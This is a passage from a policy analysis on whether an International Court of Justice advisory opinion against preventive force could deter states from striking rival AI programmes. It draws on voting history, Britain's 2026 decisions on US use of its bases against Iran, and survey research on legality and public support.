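| AI only, United States opposed, China abstains | 65 | 40 | 70 | 18 | Passes, but five short of two thirds |
| After an American strike on a Chinese data centre | 90 | 25 | 60 | 18 | Passes with two thirds |

The United States would almost certainly vote no. It has opposed every request on which the Assembly has recorded a vote since 1994, and it interprets the right of self-defence broadly and would not want the Court to narrow it. Few states reliably vote with it. Only eleven joined it against the request of December 2024, six of them Pacific island countries, according to the record of the UN General Assembly vote. But it controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, which gives it leverage that Britain lacked when it lobbied over Chagos.

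China is harder to predict. Chinese data centres are the obvious targets in the American debate, so a ruling against preventive force would suit Beijing. In June 2025 China, Russia and Pakistan proposed a Security Council resolution condemning the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, according to PassBlue's *Trump’s Orwellian Call for Peace Moments After Attacking Iran* (2025). But China may want to keep the option of sabotaging an American project. It would also resist any wording that seemed to treat Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as "another state". It seems likely to support a general question and abstain on one that draws attention to its own AI programme.

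Among middle powers, Brazil and Mexico would be natural sponsors because of their work on Article 51. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain have had data centres attacked, but they rely on American protection and would probably abstain. India has its own AI ambitions to protect, but it called its 2019 air strike in Pakistan "pre-emptive" and might not want the judges to examine that justification. Most European governments would also find abstention comfortable, since a vote against the request would look like a defence of preventive war while Russia is still fighting in Ukraine.

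An AI question would probably do worse than a general one because more governments have an interest in the subject and it has little history in the Assembly. The Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution affirms that the Charter applies to military AI but expressly leaves out civilian AI, so a sponsor could not simply add a question about commercial data centres to that agenda item.

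*The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution* (2024) records that the Assembly adopted a resolution on civilian AI by consensus. But the United States led that effort, and no state had to take a position on military strikes.

### An answer in about 2029

The sponsor would first need perhaps a year of debates and consultations to gather votes and to show the judges that the Assembly was already working on the subject. If the Assembly then approved the request in December 2027, and the Court took as long as it has on requests since 1994, the opinion would arrive between July 2028 and April 2030. The best guess is the middle of 2029.

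AI can change a great deal while the Court prepares an opinion. Two weeks before the General Assembly requested the climate opinion, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored in the bottom eighth on an American school mathematics contest. The Court delivered its opinion 28 months later. That same week, OpenAI and Google announced that newer models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

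A general opinion on the use of force would remain fairly useful as AI changed, because the rules on force do not depend on what a model can do, while an opinion about AI alone might end up describing a technology that no longer existed. The Court could not stop a state from attacking while the judges deliberated in either case, and a government that believed its last chance to attack was approaching might act before they finished.

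### What the judges might say

A sponsor would hope for the Court to say that preventive strikes are unlawful. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that it would, because it came close to saying so in 2005 in Congo's case against Uganda.

If the judges said that force is unlawful "unless an attack is imminent", they would be accepting anticipatory self-defence for the first time. Many of the Non-Aligned Movement members that had voted for the request would dislike that. Governments would also argue about what "imminent" means, and one could claim that a rival's training run was the last moment to act. The judges could avoid this by rejecting preventive force and leaving imminent attacks undecided, as the Court has before.

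The judges might instead repeat the Court's 1996 answer and say that they cannot decide about an extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. The chance of this is perhaps one in four, and higher if the question is only about AI. This answer would be worse than it was in 1996, because it would leave in doubt whether a state had a right to defend itself at all, not only which weapons it could use. Every government that fears superintelligence believes that its survival is at stake, so each could read the opinion as leaving it free to strike. Britain read the 1996 wording in a similar way in its nuclear policy.

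The judges could also hold that a preventive strike is lawful in narrow conditions, for example if the danger is catastrophic, diplomacy has failed and there will be no later chance to act. This is unlikely, but the idea has serious supporters. Lawfare describes the view that weapons of mass destruction justify force against less imminent threats, and notes that John Bolton used such an argument to argue for a strike on North Korea. If the Court listed conditions, officials on each side of an AI race could claim that the other side's programme met them.

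Either of these last two answers could encourage strikes, and the sponsor would be taking that risk to improve a legal position that is already fairly good, since most governments treat preventive force as unlawful. The general question is still worth asking, because a clear answer is much more likely than a harmful one and would make it harder to argue that the law has changed since Osirak. The balance is less favourable for the AI question, and a sponsor that could get support only for that question should probably wait.

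### Lawyers in the attacking government

If the Court advised that preventive strikes are unlawful, officials in a state planning one would have to explain to their leaders why the judges were wrong, and some might refuse to approve the operation.

The American attack on Iran in 2026 suggests that an advisory opinion would not be much of an obstacle in Washington. The United States sent the Security Council the letter that Article 51 requires, but Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concludes in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that it fails to identify a legal basis for the attack. State Department officials would once have taken more trouble over the legal argument. An opinion refuting the legal case for a strike will not stop a government that can go to war without a clear one.

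### Britain's bases in the war with Iran

Legal advice had more effect in Britain. Under a long-standing agreement, the United States needs Britain's permission to use British bases. In February 2026 Britain refused to let the United States use Diego Garcia or RAF Fairford, an airfield in Gloucestershire, for a possible campaign against Iran. In *UK refuses to let Trump use RAF bases to strike Iran*, Padgett attributes the refusal to concerns about breaking international law. Trump responded by criticising the Chagos treaty.

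Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* cites British press reports that the attorney general had warned ministers that Britain would be complicit in an unlawful attack, and so share responsibility for it, if it helped. It adds that he probably also warned them about the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression.

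The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at countries across the Gulf, hitting airports and hotels as well as American bases. On 1 March Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that he had accepted a new American request for access to British bases. The Americans could use them only to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or launchers, which he called a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026) reported that British aircraft would not join those strikes but would continue to shoot down Iranian drones and missiles.

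The UK Government (2026) published a summary of its legal position the same day. It relied on Britain's self-defence and the collective self-defence of regional allies that had asked for help. It said force was lawful where it was necessary, proportionate and "the only feasible means to deal with an ongoing armed attack". The Americans could therefore attack missile facilities involved in strikes on those allies, and Britain would notify the Security Council. The government took no position on whether the original American and Israeli attack was lawful.

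The next day, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) told Parliament that staying out of the first strikes had been "deliberate" and that Britain would not join offensive strikes. He said France and Germany were also prepared to support American action against Iran's missiles and drones.

On 20 March the government said that the permission now also covered missile sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. Orakhelashvili (2026), in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, points out that it is up to the Gulf states, at least initially, to decide on collective self-defence of the region, and that Britain had told the UN that at least three of them had asked for help. ABC News reports that Iran also fired missiles at Diego Garcia during March but did not hit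 the base.

Legal critics disagreed about whether the British position worked even in theory. Just Security's analysis calls the logic of the British decision sound but doubts that Britain could enforce the limits, because the same American bases, commanders and intelligence served both the defence of the Gulf and the wider campaign. A missile depot, for example, could be a target in both. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) finds it unclear whether the Americans were acting on Britain's behalf when they attacked the launchers, which British forces would not attack themselves.

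An earlier article on Just Security argues that the permission was unlawful. On this view, the United States could not claim to be defending the Gulf states, because it could have ended Iran's attacks on them by ending its own attack on Iran. Britain therefore could not lawfully help it. This is the stronger legal argument, though British ministers had citizens under fire in Dubai and no power to make the Americans stop.

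International law evidently kept British bases out of the first strikes and shaped the terms on which Britain later allowed their use. The initial refusal did some harm to relations with Trump. But the law did not prevent the war, and Britain dropped its refusal once Iran hit back.

Strikes on an AI programme could follow the same course. An ally asked to help with the first strike could refuse, citing the Court's opinion. If China then retaliated against American bases in Japan or Britain, those countries could argue self-defence and would probably open their bases. An opinion would therefore matter most before the first strike, especially if the attacker needed the ally's help, which was not the case in the strikes on Iran.

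The same rule on complicity also applies to sharing intelligence, such as the location of a data centre's power supply. But a refusal to share is usually secret, so the public cannot press ministers to maintain it. An agency may also not know what its partner will do with the information.

### Whether illegality lowers public support

Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, describing a use of force to randomly chosen groups and changing one detail for each. Mazepus and colleagues (2024), in *What drives support for armed humanitarian intervention*, asked more than 1,500 Dutch citizens about a military intervention to stop mass atrocities. They varied whether the Security Council had authorised it and whether its chance of success was 80 or 20 per cent. Both affected support, but authorisation mattered more.

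People also seem to apply the law without being reminded of it. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger asked 3,000 Americans to weigh legal, moral and military considerations against one another. Their answers matched several core demands of international law, although they hadn't been told that legality was at issue. The main exception was that they put saving American troops' lives above both law and morality.

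Whether foreign forces obey the law can also affect how people see them. In France, Britain and the United States, average approval of foreign combatants rose from 0.35–0.40 to 0.55–0.60 on a zero-to-one scale when respondents learned that the combatants had complied with the laws of war.

None of these experiments tested an advisory opinion on a preventive strike. Experiments on trade and human rights policies come closer to testing the effect of a court. Respondents supported a policy less when they learned that it was illegal. Support usually fell slightly further when an international court had confirmed this, but the further drop was mostly too small to be statistically significant. Most of the lost support seems to come from learning that the policy is illegal, whether or not a court has ruled on it.

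In a further result from Brazil, people were less willing to comply with an international obligation when they learned that their country had not taken part in creating it. This is awkward for the advisory route, because a great power could appeal to the same feeling by telling its public that foreign judges had ruled on its security without its consent.

The surveys are imperfect evidence about a real crisis. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, in *Breaking Bad?*, warn that such experiments may change how sensitive people are to the laws of war. Most of the surveys also polled ordinary citizens, who would not make the decision. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, included American foreign policy elites because earlier research had paid them little attention.

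An opinion might therefore reduce public support for an attacking government by a few points at home and somewhat more in allied countries. That could matter in a long campaign that needed money from a legislature, but a single night of air strikes would be over before public opinion had much effect.

### Penalties from other states

After an unlawful strike, other states would have to co-operate to end the breach and could not recognise the resulting situation as lawful, as Völkerrechtsblog notes in a discussion of the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

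These duties suit an occupation better than an air strike. Other countries can refuse to buy goods from Israel's settlements, but there is little for them to boycott after a strike destroys a data centre. The duty of non-recognition would matter more if the attacker used the strike to force its rival into a treaty limiting AI research. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, Trump called on the country to make a deal. A treaty obtained by the unlawful use of force is void under the law of treaties, so other governments could refuse to enforce such limits or help monitor them.

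Sanctions would hurt the attacking state more, but the opinion would not make them much more likely. Many Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 without waiting for an advisory opinion. Most of those governments were allies of the United States, and few would sanction it, especially if they bought their chips and cloud services from American companies. China's trading partners would face similar pressure not to impose sanctions after a Chinese strike.

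### Secrecy and fear

Requests to use allies' bases, public opinion and sanctions all depend on other people knowing what happened. A missile strike on a data centre would be visible within minutes, but sabotage of a training run might leave the victim unsure whether it had suffered an attack or a software fault. Sabotage also would not require an ally to decide whether to lend a runway, or anyone to write to the Security Council.

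Denial can work even when suspicion is strong. In survey experiments, Americans were less willing to punish a foreign government for aggression or human rights abuses if it denied the act or argued that the law did not apply. A reply from an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of the denial but was less effective against the legal argument. An advisory opinion could help answer that argument, but the Court could do little to identify an unknown saboteur.

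An opinion against preventive strikes might make bombing less attractive and covert sabotage more so. Fewer people would probably die. But a state that could not tell who had sabotaged its project might blame the wrong country, and two nuclear powers could fight over an attack that neither had carried out.

Fear of a rival's AI would weaken the opinion's influence most. The Americans in Dill and Schubiger's experiment set the law aside to save soldiers' lives, and leaders who thought a rival's AI would soon end their state's independence would have much more at stake. Few would let an advisory opinion stop a strike they saw as their last chance to prevent that. The Court would be more likely to influence leaders who were still unsure how close the danger was and needed an ally's help to act.
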